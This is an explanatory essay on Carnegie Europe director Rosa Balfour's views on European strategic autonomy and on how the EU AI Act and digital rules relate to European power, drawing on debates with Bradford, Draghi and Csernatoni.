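# Rosa Balfour on EU AI regulation and European strategic autonomy

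## Rosa Balfour, Carnegie Europe and the EU's technology laws

Rosa Balfour is a scholar of European foreign policy who has directed Carnegie Europe, a think tank in Brussels, since April 2020. Since then, European politicians have often debated strategic autonomy, meaning Europe's ability to pursue its own interests and make its own decisions, with partners where possible and alone where necessary. The EU has also written most of its rules for technology companies, including the AI Act of 2024, which regulates artificial intelligence systems according to the risk they pose. Balfour approaches both subjects from a foreign policy perspective. They are connected because Europe regulates technologies that it largely buys from abroad.

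### Balfour's career

Balfour holds Italian and British nationality and went to school in Italy, according to Eunews, an Italian news site on EU affairs, which reported her appointment at Carnegie. She studied history at Cambridge, then took a master's degree in European studies and a doctorate in international relations at the London School of Economics. She worked as a researcher in Rome and London, and by 2020 she had spent more than ten years in Brussels. There she ran the "Europe in the World" programme at the European Policy Centre, an independent think tank, before moving to the German Marshall Fund of the United States, which works on relations between Europe and America. She was a senior fellow there and for a time acting director of its Europe programme, according to the Belgrade Security Forum's speaker biography from those years, *Rosa Balfour*.

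Her early books are about EU foreign policy. The College of Europe, a postgraduate school, lists *Human Rights and Democracy in EU Foreign Policy* (2012) first among her publications. It uses Ukraine and Egypt as case studies. In 2015 she co-edited a volume on the EU's diplomatic service and the foreign ministries of its member states, and in 2016 she wrote a study of how populist parties affect foreign policy. Carnegie still gives her research subject as the link between domestic politics and Europe's role in the world.

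Balfour's first text as director, *New Carnegie Europe Director Spotlight* (Balfour, 2020), came out on 1 April 2020, when the continent was in lockdown. She argued that a decade of quarrels over how to govern the eurozone had worn down solidarity inside the EU and weakened its position outside. She expected the EU to keep failing to deal with the conflicts around it, but she also thought that Europe, as a "laboratory of cooperation and multilateralism", was the best candidate to rebuild global governance. She mentioned technology only as a hopeful sign, saying that more digital work might speed the move to a greener economy and that small firms were already 3D-printing parts for medical equipment. She did not discuss who owned the technology or who should regulate it.

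Balfour has written little on AI law itself. Her official Carnegie Endowment biography, *Rosa Balfour*, lists her expertise as foreign policy, security, democracy, civil society, the EU, Europe, Western Europe and the United Kingdom, but not technology. Her nearest thing to a technology post is at EU Cyber Direct, a project on cyber diplomacy. Its profile page, *Rosa Balfour*, lists her as "Project Coordinator" but describes no technical or legal work under that title. A collection on economic statecraft, the use of economic tools for foreign policy ends, is closer in substance, though Balfour wrote it with a large group of co-authors.

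### Carnegie Europe

Carnegie Europe is the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation with its headquarters in Washington. It was founded in 2007 and is a non-profit, according to On Think Tanks, which studies such institutes. Much of its early work was bringing Carnegie scholars from other countries to a Brussels audience. Carnegie Europe (2010) announced that the centre would also strengthen its own research. Its director at the time, Fabrice Pothier, said this was because the new Lisbon Treaty meant Europe had to think harder about its role in the world.

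Foreign and security policy is still the core of Carnegie Europe's work. The centre groups its work under three headings, Europe's global and regional role, its governance problems and its future, and places AI and climate under the last. LobbyFacts' *Carnegie Europe* reproduces the centre's entry in the EU's public register of organisations that try to influence its policy. The main EU files in the entry are climate and environment, external relations, foreign and security policy, and institutional affairs. Digital policy is not listed, although colleagues of Balfour's publish on AI.

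A director of such a centre runs the institution and also works as one of its scholars. Balfour writes commentary under her own name, edits and co-writes longer studies, and takes part in public discussions. She also gave a keynote, *Do think tanks matter?*, at a 2026 conference of think tanks. She does not set a line that the other scholars must follow. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy and says so in a notice printed with its texts. The notice on Balfour's first text adds that the views are those of the author. A paper by another Carnegie scholar is therefore not evidence of what Balfour thinks, even if her centre published it. Her questions to guests when she chairs a debate may not reflect her views either, since moderators often voice a view to have someone answer it.

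### The digital rulebook

People in Brussels often speak of the EU's digital rulebook, meaning mainly four laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, such as the person's consent. It also lets people see, correct and in many cases delete the data a company holds on them.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to act on illegal content once they know about it and to tell users why their posts were removed. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess the wider risks of their services, reduce those risks and submit to outside audits.

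The Digital Markets Act, from the same year, is about competition. It applies to a handful of "gatekeepers", companies whose app stores, search engines or messaging services other businesses can hardly avoid. For example, it forbids them from ranking their own products above a rival's.

The AI Act is the newest of the four, and it overlaps with the others. If a very large social network builds a chatbot into its service, both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act apply. A company that wants to test its AI system for bias may need data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, so the AI Act has to specify when such a test is lawful.

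### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by use into four levels of risk, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes with examples. The highest level covers practices that the law bans, of which there have been nine since December 2026. They include social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

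High-risk systems are the next tier down, and companies may sell them if they meet strict conditions. They include software that scores exams, sorts job applications, decides who gets a loan or examines visa requests, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in transport or in robot-assisted surgery. Before such a system reaches the market, its maker must assess and reduce its risks, use good data to prevent discrimination, keep logs, document how the system works, and design it so that a human can oversee it.

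The law imposes only transparency requirements on a third group of systems. Chatbot users should know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. All other AI systems, such as spam filters and video games, face no new duties. The Commission says these remaining systems make up the vast majority of AI in use in the EU.

This scheme works better for a tool with one purpose than for a large model that can write code, give medical advice and draft a court ruling, so the Act has separate rules for what it calls general-purpose AI models. Their makers must meet duties on transparency and copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is so capable or so widely used that it could cause harm on a large scale (the Act calls this "systemic risk"), its maker must also assess and mitigate that risk. The 2024 text presumes such a risk once training takes more than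 10^25 calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts.

National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, while the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has sole charge of general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. It has also supervised most products that companies build on their own models since the summer of 2026, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and finance. During inspections concerning these products, its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices.

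### The timetable in December 2026

The Act became law in August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates, and in 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding part. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the postponement.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
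| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins, including against makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; older generators must mark their output as AI-made |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and migration (originally 2 August 2026) |
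| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, negotiators agreed in May 2026, and the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started. In the preamble, the legislators say they delayed the rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that are supposed to check them, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

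National governments explained the change in more political terms. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The Council described it as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law that followed two 2024 reports on Europe's economy, one by Enrico Letta and one by Mario Draghi. Both explanations can be true, but late standards are a problem that time solves, whereas a belief that the rules themselves hold Europe back could lead to further cuts.

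Besides delaying the rules, the amendment took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and left AI safety in that sector to the EU's machinery law. It also gave somewhat larger companies some of the relief that small ones already had. It keeps a generous exemption for high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates. These are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

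The law became stricter in one respect. Its ninth ban, on "nudification" apps, covers systems built to undress real people in pictures, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, had made thousands of nude images of people, including minors. Whether the ban works will depend on national authorities. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a warning from 81 members of the European Parliament that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce it.

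In December 2026, then, the bans, the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models apply, and the high-risk rules do not.

### The Brussels effect, technological sovereignty and strategic autonomy

EU laws can change what companies do far from Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and if making two versions of a product costs more than making one, it makes the European version for everybody. For example, the EU required new phones to use a common charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple moved its new iPhones to that port worldwide in 2023. Foreign governments may then copy the rule, partly because their own exporters already follow it. The effect is weaker where a company can easily vary its product by region. Software companies often can,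 and may switch a feature off only for European users.

Technological sovereignty means control over the technologies a society depends on, such as chips, cloud services and AI models, which is different from the power to regulate them. A farm that no cable reaches can get its internet from Starlink, a satellite network owned by the American company SpaceX. European law can regulate how SpaceX handles the farmer's data, but it cannot supply another network if the company raises prices, limits coverage or falls out with a European government. In *Starlink Should Make Europe Act Strategically*, a commentary for Carnegie Europe's blog, Judy Dempsey (2026) blamed Europe's failure to act in its own interest on competing national interests, too many EU institutions and too little political will. This diagnosis is Dempsey's and should not be attributed to Balfour.

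Strategic autonomy is the broadest of these ideas. It began in defence, where EU leaders used the phrase in 2013 about Europe's arms industry, and the EU's Global Strategy of 2016 made it an ambition for the whole Union. Politicians have since extended it to energy, medicines, chips and AI. It does not require Europe to make everything at home. A government with two reliable foreign suppliers may be freer to refuse a demand from either than a government with one weak domestic supplier. People who agree that Europe needs strategic autonomy can disagree about how much technology it has to own.

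## What Balfour means by strategic autonomy

Balfour seldom defines strategic autonomy, so readers have to infer her meaning from what she asks the EU to do. What she asks for has changed a good deal since 2021, mostly because the United States has changed.

### Autonomy inside the alliance

In *Working With the Biden Administration*, published six days after Joe Biden became president, Balfour (2021) warned Europeans against "lazy transatlanticism", the hope that relations would return to what they had been before Donald Trump. She thought the two sides had been drifting apart for years, as European opinion of the United States fell and American strategists turned towards Asia. She also thought neither had a closer partner. She wrote, "Transatlanticism and strategic autonomy are not mutually exclusive."

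She reasoned that Washington itself would want a more capable Europe. It would expect Europeans to keep Russia at a distance, take the lead in the eastern Mediterranean and Libya, and pay more of NATO's costs. An EU that could do these things would be more independent and a better ally.

She advised the EU to begin with its existing strengths, which were its role in setting norms and standards for the rest of the world, its economic weight, and its diplomats everywhere. She also advised it to work in smaller and looser groups, because outsiders find its procedures cumbersome. Her example was the "E3" of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had put the EU's foreign policy chief in charge of nuclear talks with Iran.

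All this depends on Balfour's stated premise that the Biden administration and the EU "share similar worldviews". Washington will welcome a stronger ally as long as both want roughly the same things. She expected disagreements, above all about China, and wanted the EU to be frank about them, but she did not plan for an American government hostile to the EU itself. The US Mission to the EU supported the publication, but Balfour also wrote that Western hegemony was over and that the alliance had to adjust.

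### When interdependence became a weakness

By late 2024 Balfour was writing about the economy as well as diplomacy. *Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union* (Balfour, Baroncelli and colleagues, 2024) examined the EU's economic statecraft in areas such as trade, technology and defence. Balfour wrote the introduction and conclusion with Sinan Ülgen, a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe, and wrote one chapter alone.

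The introduction starts in the 1990s, when the single market had tied European economies together and helped to keep the peace. The market's size made the EU a sought-after trading partner, and the EU tried to spread the same model abroad. "Thirty years later, the EU's strength has turned into a liability," Balfour and Ülgen write. An open economy has foreign suppliers and customers that it cannot quickly replace, and a hostile government can use weaponised interdependence by threatening to cut them off, as Russia did with gas. This troubles the EU more than most powers because the EU was an attempt to reduce political conflict through trade.

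Balfour and Ülgen do not see a simple choice between autonomy and interdependence. Protectionist measures may lead other countries to retaliate or stop cooperating. Erik Jones, a colleague who wrote the volume's historical chapter, doubts that the global economy can survive a contest in which every government seeks more autonomy. Balfour and Ülgen want the EU to "relearn the art of the strategic management of interdependence". They suggest new global rules that would permit some subsidies for green and digital industries, talks with the countries that the EU's carbon tariff hurts, and better offers to countries that own critical minerals. These measures would not give Europe chip factories, but they might keep partners from turning away while Europe builds them.

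The EU's compromise formula is "open strategic autonomy", which means reducing risky dependence while staying open to trade and cooperation. In 2021 the Dutch and Spanish prime ministers jointly argued that autonomy should lead to "greater resilience and interdependence" rather than independence. Balfour and Ülgen are lukewarm about the formula, which they say leaves "much room for ambiguity, discretion, and problems of definition". For example, both a government that wants to subsidise its car makers and one that wants more trade deals can support it.

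They are more critical of the word "sovereignty". They question whether it is appropriate at all, because they see such a large gap between ambition and reality in technology, innovation and defence. Their colleague Raluca Csernatoni makes this argument in detail for technology in the same volume. The word matters because sovereignty suggests full control, and such a distant goal gives officials little help in deciding which dependence to tackle first.

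### Why economic statecraft needs consent

In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, "EU Political Legitimacy in a Postneoliberal World", Balfour explains why the EU might fail even if it found the money for all this.

Balfour's first premise is that the EU rests on interests rather than a shared identity, so it cannot count on the loyalty that a nation state enjoys. Governments and citizens need other reasons to accept its authority. Scholars usually look for those reasons in representation, fair procedures and good results. Balfour thinks this leaves too much out. She names four sources of legitimacy and considers all of them under strain.

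| Source | How it used to work | What strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between Brussels and member states | Governments agreed unanimously to hand over particular powers | The Commission gained new tasks in each crisis, such as buying vaccines |
| Shared norms | The single market promised companies a level playing field | Richer states subsidise their own industries |
| Political consensus | Christian democrats, social democrats and liberals compromised on markets and welfare | The centre has shrunk and the radical right has grown |
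| Standing abroad | The EU championed trade rules and cooperation | Partners from Brazil to Indonesia accuse it of protectionism |

The next premise is that national governments let Brussels run trade policy, mostly out of public view, but kept foreign and security policy for themselves. This division was tolerable while trade looked like a technical matter, but economic statecraft joins trade and security policy. If a foreign state-owned company wants to buy a port, the decision is about both investment and security. To screen such purchases, governments have to accept more interference from Brussels in matters they regard as their own.

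Another question is who pays. State aid in the EU tripled between 2015 and 2021. From March 2022 to August 2023 the Commission approved another €733 billion, and Germany accounted for half. Companies in countries with weaker public finances have to compete with subsidised German rivals in a market that is supposed to treat them equally. Common funding would avoid this problem, but the EU's budget is only about 1 percent of its economic output, and governments were sceptical when Mario Draghi said Europe needed to invest €800 billion a year.

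Party politics makes agreement even harder. Many radical-right parties favour protecting the national economy, but most of them reject the EU powers that joint protection would require. A majority of politicians could therefore favour protection and still not agree on a European version of it.

Balfour concludes that the EU's economic statecraft will remain uncertain until the EU has a new bargain over who governs, clearer norms, and some consistency between its conduct at home and its principles abroad. She doubts that the EU can balance openness and security at all in such a competitive world. Nine days after the volume came out, with Trump newly elected, Balfour and Ülgen again told the EU, in *Europe's Fledgling Economic Statecraft and the Trump Challenge* (2024), to recognise the trade-off between economic security and its identity as a champion of rules.

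The subsidy figures are her best evidence because they show a founding norm already weakening. Her assumption that agreement has to come before action is less well supported. The EU bought vaccines and paid for weapons for Ukraine without any new bargain of the kind she describes. Five months later, Balfour noted that the EU was doing well in opinion polls, probably thanks to Trump. A foreign threat can produce consent faster than negotiation does, though that consent may not last.

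### Plan B

The premise of 2021 collapsed in February 2025. Balfour (2025) writes in *Europe Tried to Trump-Proof Itself. Now It's Crafting a Plan B* that at some point between Trump's conversation with Vladimir Putin on the 12th and the televised humiliation of Volodymyr Zelensky on the 28th, Europeans realised they could no longer rely on the United States. Their attempts to manage Trump with flattery and "cheque book diplomacy" had failed. By her figures, the economic ties at stake amounted to $9.5 trillion and 16 million jobs.

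The first part of the new plan was to support Ukraine, which she called Europe's first line of defence. London and Paris were organising a "coalition of the willing" to do this, which let most European states work together while Hungary held up decisions inside the EU.

The second was defence, where governments were preparing to spend more than 3 percent of their national income. Balfour warned that money alone would not enable Europe to defend itself, because its arms industry and its purchasing are fragmented. According to Catherine Hoeffler, a Geneva political scientist who contributed to the 2024 volume, 78 percent of EU members' arms purchases in the first years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came from outside the EU. The United States supplied 80 percent of those, or more than three-fifths of the total. Larger budgets are supposed to end this dependence, but they will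 deepen it if governments keep buying this way.

Balfour also wanted defence to be part of a broader strategy of economic and technological innovation, because she thought voters would bear the cost of rearmament more willingly if it came with growth. She pointed to existing recommendations on competitiveness for the details, and did not say which technologies should take priority.

The third part was trade. The EU had finalised an agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, had promised to finish one with India by the end of 2025, and was discussing others with countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Balfour imagined the EU as a node in a trading network that offered an alternative to American protectionism. Part of her answer to interdependence was therefore to trade with more partners. This is a more practical idea of autonomy than anything in the 2024 volume, but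 Balfour had many doubts about it: few governments were popular, the money would be hard to sustain, and the turn to security would damage Europe's soft power.

One of those doubts was that "transatlantic nostalgia" might slow everything down if Washington became friendlier. The same line of thought appears in the "lazy transatlanticism" of 2021 and in an article Balfour wrote for *Le Monde* in early 2026, which Carnegie Europe lists as "Dependence on the US is Deeply Rooted in the European Mindset". If dependence is partly a habit of mind, Europe could buy all the equipment it lacks and still wait for Washington to decide.

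However, it is hard to tell whether a government stays close to Washington out of habit or calculation. A government with Russia on its border and no substitute for American forces has good reason to do so, whatever its mindset. Observers could distinguish the two only once Europe had its own substitutes, because only a government acting from calculation would then loosen its ties.

### A civic power

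In July 2026, in *Europe from Scratch*, Balfour's colleague Richard Youngs (2026) asked eleven experts how they would organise Europe if they could begin again. He wanted ideals and told them not to dwell on feasibility. Balfour's chapter, which she wrote alone, is therefore her most ambitious text, and in it she moves away from strategic autonomy in some ways.

Balfour mentions strategic autonomy only once, alongside "a stronger European identity", as part of the rhetoric that accompanied the EU's retreat from universal values. She distrusts the talk of identity most. Nations have historically built their identities by marking out enemies and borders, and she thinks European integration never rested on a common sense of belonging. She would prefer a civic identity based on values and international law. She also thinks the EU should drop the Commission's label of "geopolitical Europe" and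 stop trying to become a great power of the old kind. She writes that the EU is "mighty in trade and regulation but dependent on others in security", and argues that it should use the strengths it has.

Balfour argues for openness partly because Europe is less self-sufficient than the United States and China and slower to make decisions. Without those advantages, she argues, a Europe that turned inward "is bound to fail". She proposes that willing countries work together on a few global public goods, such as climate action, maritime security and "human-centered technology". The EU would not have to take part as a bloc. She borrows the political scientist Amitav Acharya's phrase "world minus one" to describe a system of international cooperation that continues without the United States. In 2021 she had hoped to bring Washington back into that system.

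Partners will join only if they believe the EU means what it says, and Balfour sees plenty of reasons for them to doubt it. She cites its harsh treatment of migrants, its defence agreements with military dictatorships, and the contrast between its demands for support over Ukraine and its response to Israel's operations in Gaza and Lebanon. Her 2024 chapter raised the same worry about the EU's standing abroad, but with much milder examples.

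The chapter does not solve the security problem, because a reputation for following international law will not replace American troops or intelligence if Washington withdraws them. Balfour admits the proposal is utopian, but adds that avoiding utopias has not got Europe out of its crisis either.

### Kundnani's objection

Hans Kundnani, a British writer on European politics, thinks that most calls for strategic autonomy ignore the reasons Europe does not already have it. He argued this in "Europe Can't 'Trump-Proof' Itself", published in the American magazine *Dissent* before the 2024 US election. He developed the point after Trump's return in "The magical thinking behind European unity" (*New Statesman*, 2025). Neither article is about Balfour in particular, but her 2026 chapter uses his phrase "imperial amnesia" for the way Europeans forget their colonial past.

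He begins by denying that "Europe" is a single actor. The EU no longer includes Britain, which matters a great deal for European security. Quarrels with Washington also tend to divide Europeans, as the Iraq war did in 2003. Balfour has a fair answer in the flexible groups she recommended in 2021. The coalition for Ukraine that she described in 2025, for example, was led by Britain and did not need Hungary. Such groups can send weapons but cannot renew EU sanctions or sign EU trade agreements, so they can do only part of what she wants Europe to do.

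Kundnani's second complaint is that analysts write as if the far right held power only in Hungary, when it also governed in Italy and the Netherlands and often agreed with Trump. This does not apply to Balfour, who named the radical right as one of the main obstacles in her 2024 chapter and has since written a paper on it with Stefan Lehne and Elena Ventura. Viktor Orbán's defeat in Hungary in April 2026 removed the most persistent obstructer, but as Youngs points out, one or two governments can still block the rest.

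He also accuses foreign policy analysts of "European security voluntarism", by which he means treating unity as a matter of will. Balfour's legitimacy argument is close to the structural account he asks for. But he also wants to know how Europe can overcome the barriers, and she sets out what is required without explaining how to achieve it. Chris Bickerton, a Cambridge political scientist who also contributed to *Europe from Scratch*, does propose a way forward, which is to let citizens vote on whether to stay in NATO, join a new European organisation or do without either. Such votes could give autonomy the consent that Balfour says it lacks, but they could also end the pursuit of it.

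Balfour does not answer Kundnani's remaining objection. He argues that for Germany or Poland, autonomy from the United States would mean depending on other Europeans, above all on France, which is the EU's only nuclear power and may elect a far-right president in 2027. He concedes that someone could defend this exchange, since France's interests may be closer to its neighbours' than American interests are, but says that almost nobody tries. Balfour could argue that several partners bound by common laws are safer than one distant protector, but in these texts she neither does so nor discusses who would control a European nuclear deterrent.

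## The AI Act and digital rules as a source of European power

Balfour counted regulation among the EU's strengths in both 2021 and 2026, but she did not explain in either text how EU laws give the EU power elsewhere, or whether the AI Act does so. One of her guests and several of her colleagues have tried to answer these questions, and they reach different conclusions.

### What Balfour has said about AI law

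Balfour does not appear to have published anything of her own on the AI Act. She has commented on it only briefly, mostly in questions to other people. Carnegie has left close analysis of the law to specialists such as Pouget (2022), who wrote about the draft in *Institutional Context* from its technology programme in Washington.

Balfour's most direct remarks come from an online public debate that Carnegie Europe held on 19 May 2026 and later released as the Europe Inside Out podcast episode *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?* She moderated the debate, which was about whether Europe was in danger of becoming an American or a Chinese colony. Her guests were Anu Bradford, the law professor who named the Brussels effect and a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, and Noah Barkin, a senior adviser at the research firm Rhodium Group who writes about China's dealings with Europe. The invitation,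 Balfour, Bradford and Barkin's *Is Europe in Danger of Becoming a U.S. or China Colony?* (2026), asks whether critiques of Europe's "regulation-first model" are justified. Carnegie credits that page to all three speakers, so it is unclear who chose the phrase.

Balfour asked Bradford whether regulation had been "losing its edge because of weaponization", meaning the way other powers now use Europe's dependence on them as a threat. She also asked how Europe could make better use of its regulatory power, and how Bradford would frame her book on the Brussels effect if she were writing it now. Balfour said that until recently Europeans had been talking about how the GDPR worked, but now even Mario Draghi wanted to pause AI regulation. She asked whether this was the moment to pause, to double down, or to leap ahead and think about the rules that the future would require.

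After Bradford answered, Balfour gave one opinion of her own, in a single sentence before her next question. She said that a regulated, "human centric" technological environment, with human rights at its centre, "is attractive well beyond Europe". She presented this as a return to Bradford's points, but she also said "I think", so it is fair to treat the view as hers. The remark doesn't show which of the three courses she prefers, because someone can believe that Europe's approach appeals to the rest of the world and still want to delay part of the AI Act or rewrite it.

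### Bradford's answer

Bradford broadly agreed that regulation is becoming a weaker source of European power. She uses the term regulatory sovereignty for the ability to write laws that reflect one's own values. In her edited remarks, published with an essay by Barkin as *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* (Barkin and Bradford, 2026), she describes it as one of the EU's core sources of power in the world. But the EU can no longer pass such laws without a response from Washington, and she admitted that she had not foreseen this when she wrote her books.

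Bradford had sounded more confident nine months earlier. In an opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), she argued that Donald Trump could remove the rules for AI companies at home but not abroad. American companies that want European customers have to follow European law, so the EU might well thwart his plans for an industry that regulates itself. Her two statements are compatible, because controlling access to its market gives the EU power over companies but much less over a government prepared to protect them.

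Asked about the pause, Balfour defended the EU's digital laws as a way to shape technology as European citizens want, though she was willing to simplify them. She called it "a very false dichotomy" to say that Europe must either regulate technology or develop it, as people in Brussels increasingly do. She said Europe needs a competitive technology sector because there is no security without prosperity, but that neither rules alone nor removing them will produce one. She predicted that if the EU dismantled the AI Act today, Europe would still not be producing many AI companies five years from now.

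Bradford blames the gap with the United States on four other things. Europe has no real single market for digital services, so a growing start-up must deal with 27 sets of rules. Its capital markets are also divided, which makes it hard for young companies to raise the money to expand at home. Bankruptcy law punishes founders who fail, which discourages the risky projects that new technology depends on. And talented engineers and founders from around the world have chosen America, often by way of its universities. Bradford sees an opportunity for Europe to invite them instead, because the Trump administration has made immigrants less welcome.

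The single market is also an argument for the AI Act. Without an EU law, national governments would probably have written their own, and as Bradford put it, "one AI act is much better than 27 different AI Acts." But a common law helps companies only if officials apply it the same way everywhere, and national authorities enforce most of the Act. In *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (2025), Raluca Csernatoni tells her interviewer, Sinan Ülgen, that governments differ in their enthusiasm for the EU's digital laws and in their capacity to enforce them, which leads to uneven results.

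Bradford's last argument was that regulation can restore some of the public's trust in AI, which would make people more willing to use it. She thinks the backlash against AI in the United States comes from people who no longer believe that companies are developing it for the benefit of society.

### The case for a pause

Nobody in the debate argued for a pause. Barkin spoke about China, and when Balfour asked him about competitiveness, he too called for a complete single market and more capital for growing companies. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, proposed a pause elsewhere, but it was narrower than Balfour's question implied. In a September 2025 speech, a year after his report on Europe's economy, he said the AI Act's bans had caused no major trouble. He wanted to delay the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

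In his 2024 report, Draghi wrote that Europe "largely missed out on the digital revolution led by the internet" (quoted in Csernatoni 2025, *The EU's AI Power Play*). He attributed most of the productivity gap with the United States to the technology sector and noted that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Europe risked missing out on AI too. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States, and only 11 percent of its companies used the technology. Draghi saw inconsistent and restrictive regulation as a large part of the problem. If he is right, new regulatory obligations will do the most harm now, while Europe is trying to catch up.

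Strict rules may also undermine the influence they are meant to give Europe. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* describes growing evidence that technology firms will withhold new services from Europe or offer Europeans a worse version. When firms do this, the Brussels effect disappears and Europeans are worse off.

The timing supports Bradford's argument, at least about the past. The GDPR began to apply years after Europe missed the internet boom, and the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so neither can have caused the original gap. Draghi also agrees with her that barriers between EU countries are the larger obstacle. *Can Europe compete in a world dominated by the U.S. and China?*, published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, cites him on these barriers and says they are equivalent to tariffs of 45 percent on manufactured goods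 and 110 percent on services.

The high-risk rules will still have a cost once they apply. Bradford's prediction about repealing the Act shows only that she thinks other causes matter more. A minor cause may be worth removing if it is the easiest to remove. The EU can postpone a law in months, whereas reforming bankruptcy law in 27 countries would take many years. Csernatoni, who opposes deregulation, concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors.

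The EU has now given Draghi much of what he asked for by postponing the rules for high-risk AI. The delay will give officials time to finish the technical standards, but they will learn little from it about whether the rules cost too much, because companies discover most of a law's drawbacks by complying.

### Do other countries want European rules?

Balfour's remark about the appeal of a human-centred model points to a different kind of power from the Brussels effect, which works whatever companies think of the rules. Balfour claims that people elsewhere want what the rules protect. If so, European ideas could spread without a threat of exclusion from the European market, even where that market matters little.

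Privacy law gives Balfour some support. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts how governments in many parts of the world introduced rules modeled on the GDPR. It is hard to know how many did so because they admired the European law and how many because they wanted easier trade with Europe.

ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) opposes her view. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls the mandatory adoption of EU-style digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that such rules slow the spread of technology in poorer countries, raise compliance costs and make local firms less able to compete with Western ones. Balfour has in mind countries that copy a law because their citizens want it, and the word "imperialism" does not fit them. The objection about cost still applies,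 because a start-up in Nairobi may not be able to afford the compliance department that a large American company can.

Balfour's own writing on the EU's damaged reputation abroad also gives reason for caution. A 2024 Carnegie Europe paper on digital diplomacy advised the EU to include other countries' hopes and concerns in its own story about technology, which would hardly be necessary if the EU's model were persuasive on its own.

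The AI Act exempts AI used for national security, which raises doubts about how central human rights are to the law. According to Csernatoni, the exemption in effect lets governments use AI for mass surveillance in public places, for example at protests or borders. She asks how the EU can credibly champion human-centric AI abroad with such an exemption at home. Foreign governments that dislike the EU's lectures can make the same point.

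### Carnegie Europe's research on AI, and Balfour's part in it

Csernatoni has written most of what Carnegie Europe has published on AI under Balfour's direction. Balfour has contributed as an editor and commentator. The 2021 collection she edited on relations with the Biden administration included a chapter by Bradford and Csernatoni on a transatlantic technology alliance. The 2024 volume on economic statecraft has a chapter by Csernatoni called "The EU's Vision for Technological Leadership". Csernatoni also thanks Balfour, among others, for comments on drafts of her long papers of 2024 and 2025. Balfour therefore knew their arguments before publication, but commenting on the drafts doesn't mean she agreed with them.

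Her role at EU Cyber Direct, a cyber diplomacy project that lists her as coordinator, shows even less about her views. The project has published work on AI, including Csernatoni and Mavrona's *The Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Nexus* (2022), which found the EU's many initiatives in the field badly fragmented. But a coordinator may manage a project's staff and budget without shaping any of its papers.

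Carnegie's scholars differ on whether the AI Act can set a standard for the world. Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, doubted it. The Brussels effect works best where the EU is the first to regulate and others have no rules of their own. By early 2024 the OECD, the G7, the United Nations, the Council of Europe, the United States and China had all produced principles or rules for AI. EU lawmakers hurried the Act through partly because they feared losing their lead. Csernatoni expected some of its provisions to influence global markets, but she thought Europe could not set a comprehensive standard alone because it had few large technology companies, modest investment and no common foreign policy on AI. Bradford's article of August 2025 is more hopeful. By then Washington had turned against regulating AI, so it was no longer competing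 with the EU to set the rules, but it had become an opponent of the EU's approach.

In her 2025 paper, Csernatoni warned that the EU might weaken its own rules. Her main example was the AI liability directive, a proposal the European Commission had just dropped. The AI Act mostly governs what companies must do before they sell a system, while the directive would have covered what happens after a system has hurt someone. Victims often cannot prove how an AI system caused their loss, because they cannot see inside it, so the directive would have let courts presume the link in some cases. Csernatoni argued that without it, people harmed by AI lose an important route to compensation and the EU loses credibility as a rule-maker. She wanted the EU to keep its safeguards and pair them with an industrial policy that included much more investment, shared digital infrastructure and clearer rules for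 AI with both civilian and military uses.

Her two papers partly conflict. If the Act was never likely to become the world's standard, the EU has less influence to lose by softening it than she suggests. The argument about victims is stronger because it does not depend on what other countries do. In her interview with Ülgen two weeks later, Csernatoni was a little more accommodating. She said some pragmatism might make the Act less divisive in relations with Washington, but repeated that going too far would damage the EU's credibility.

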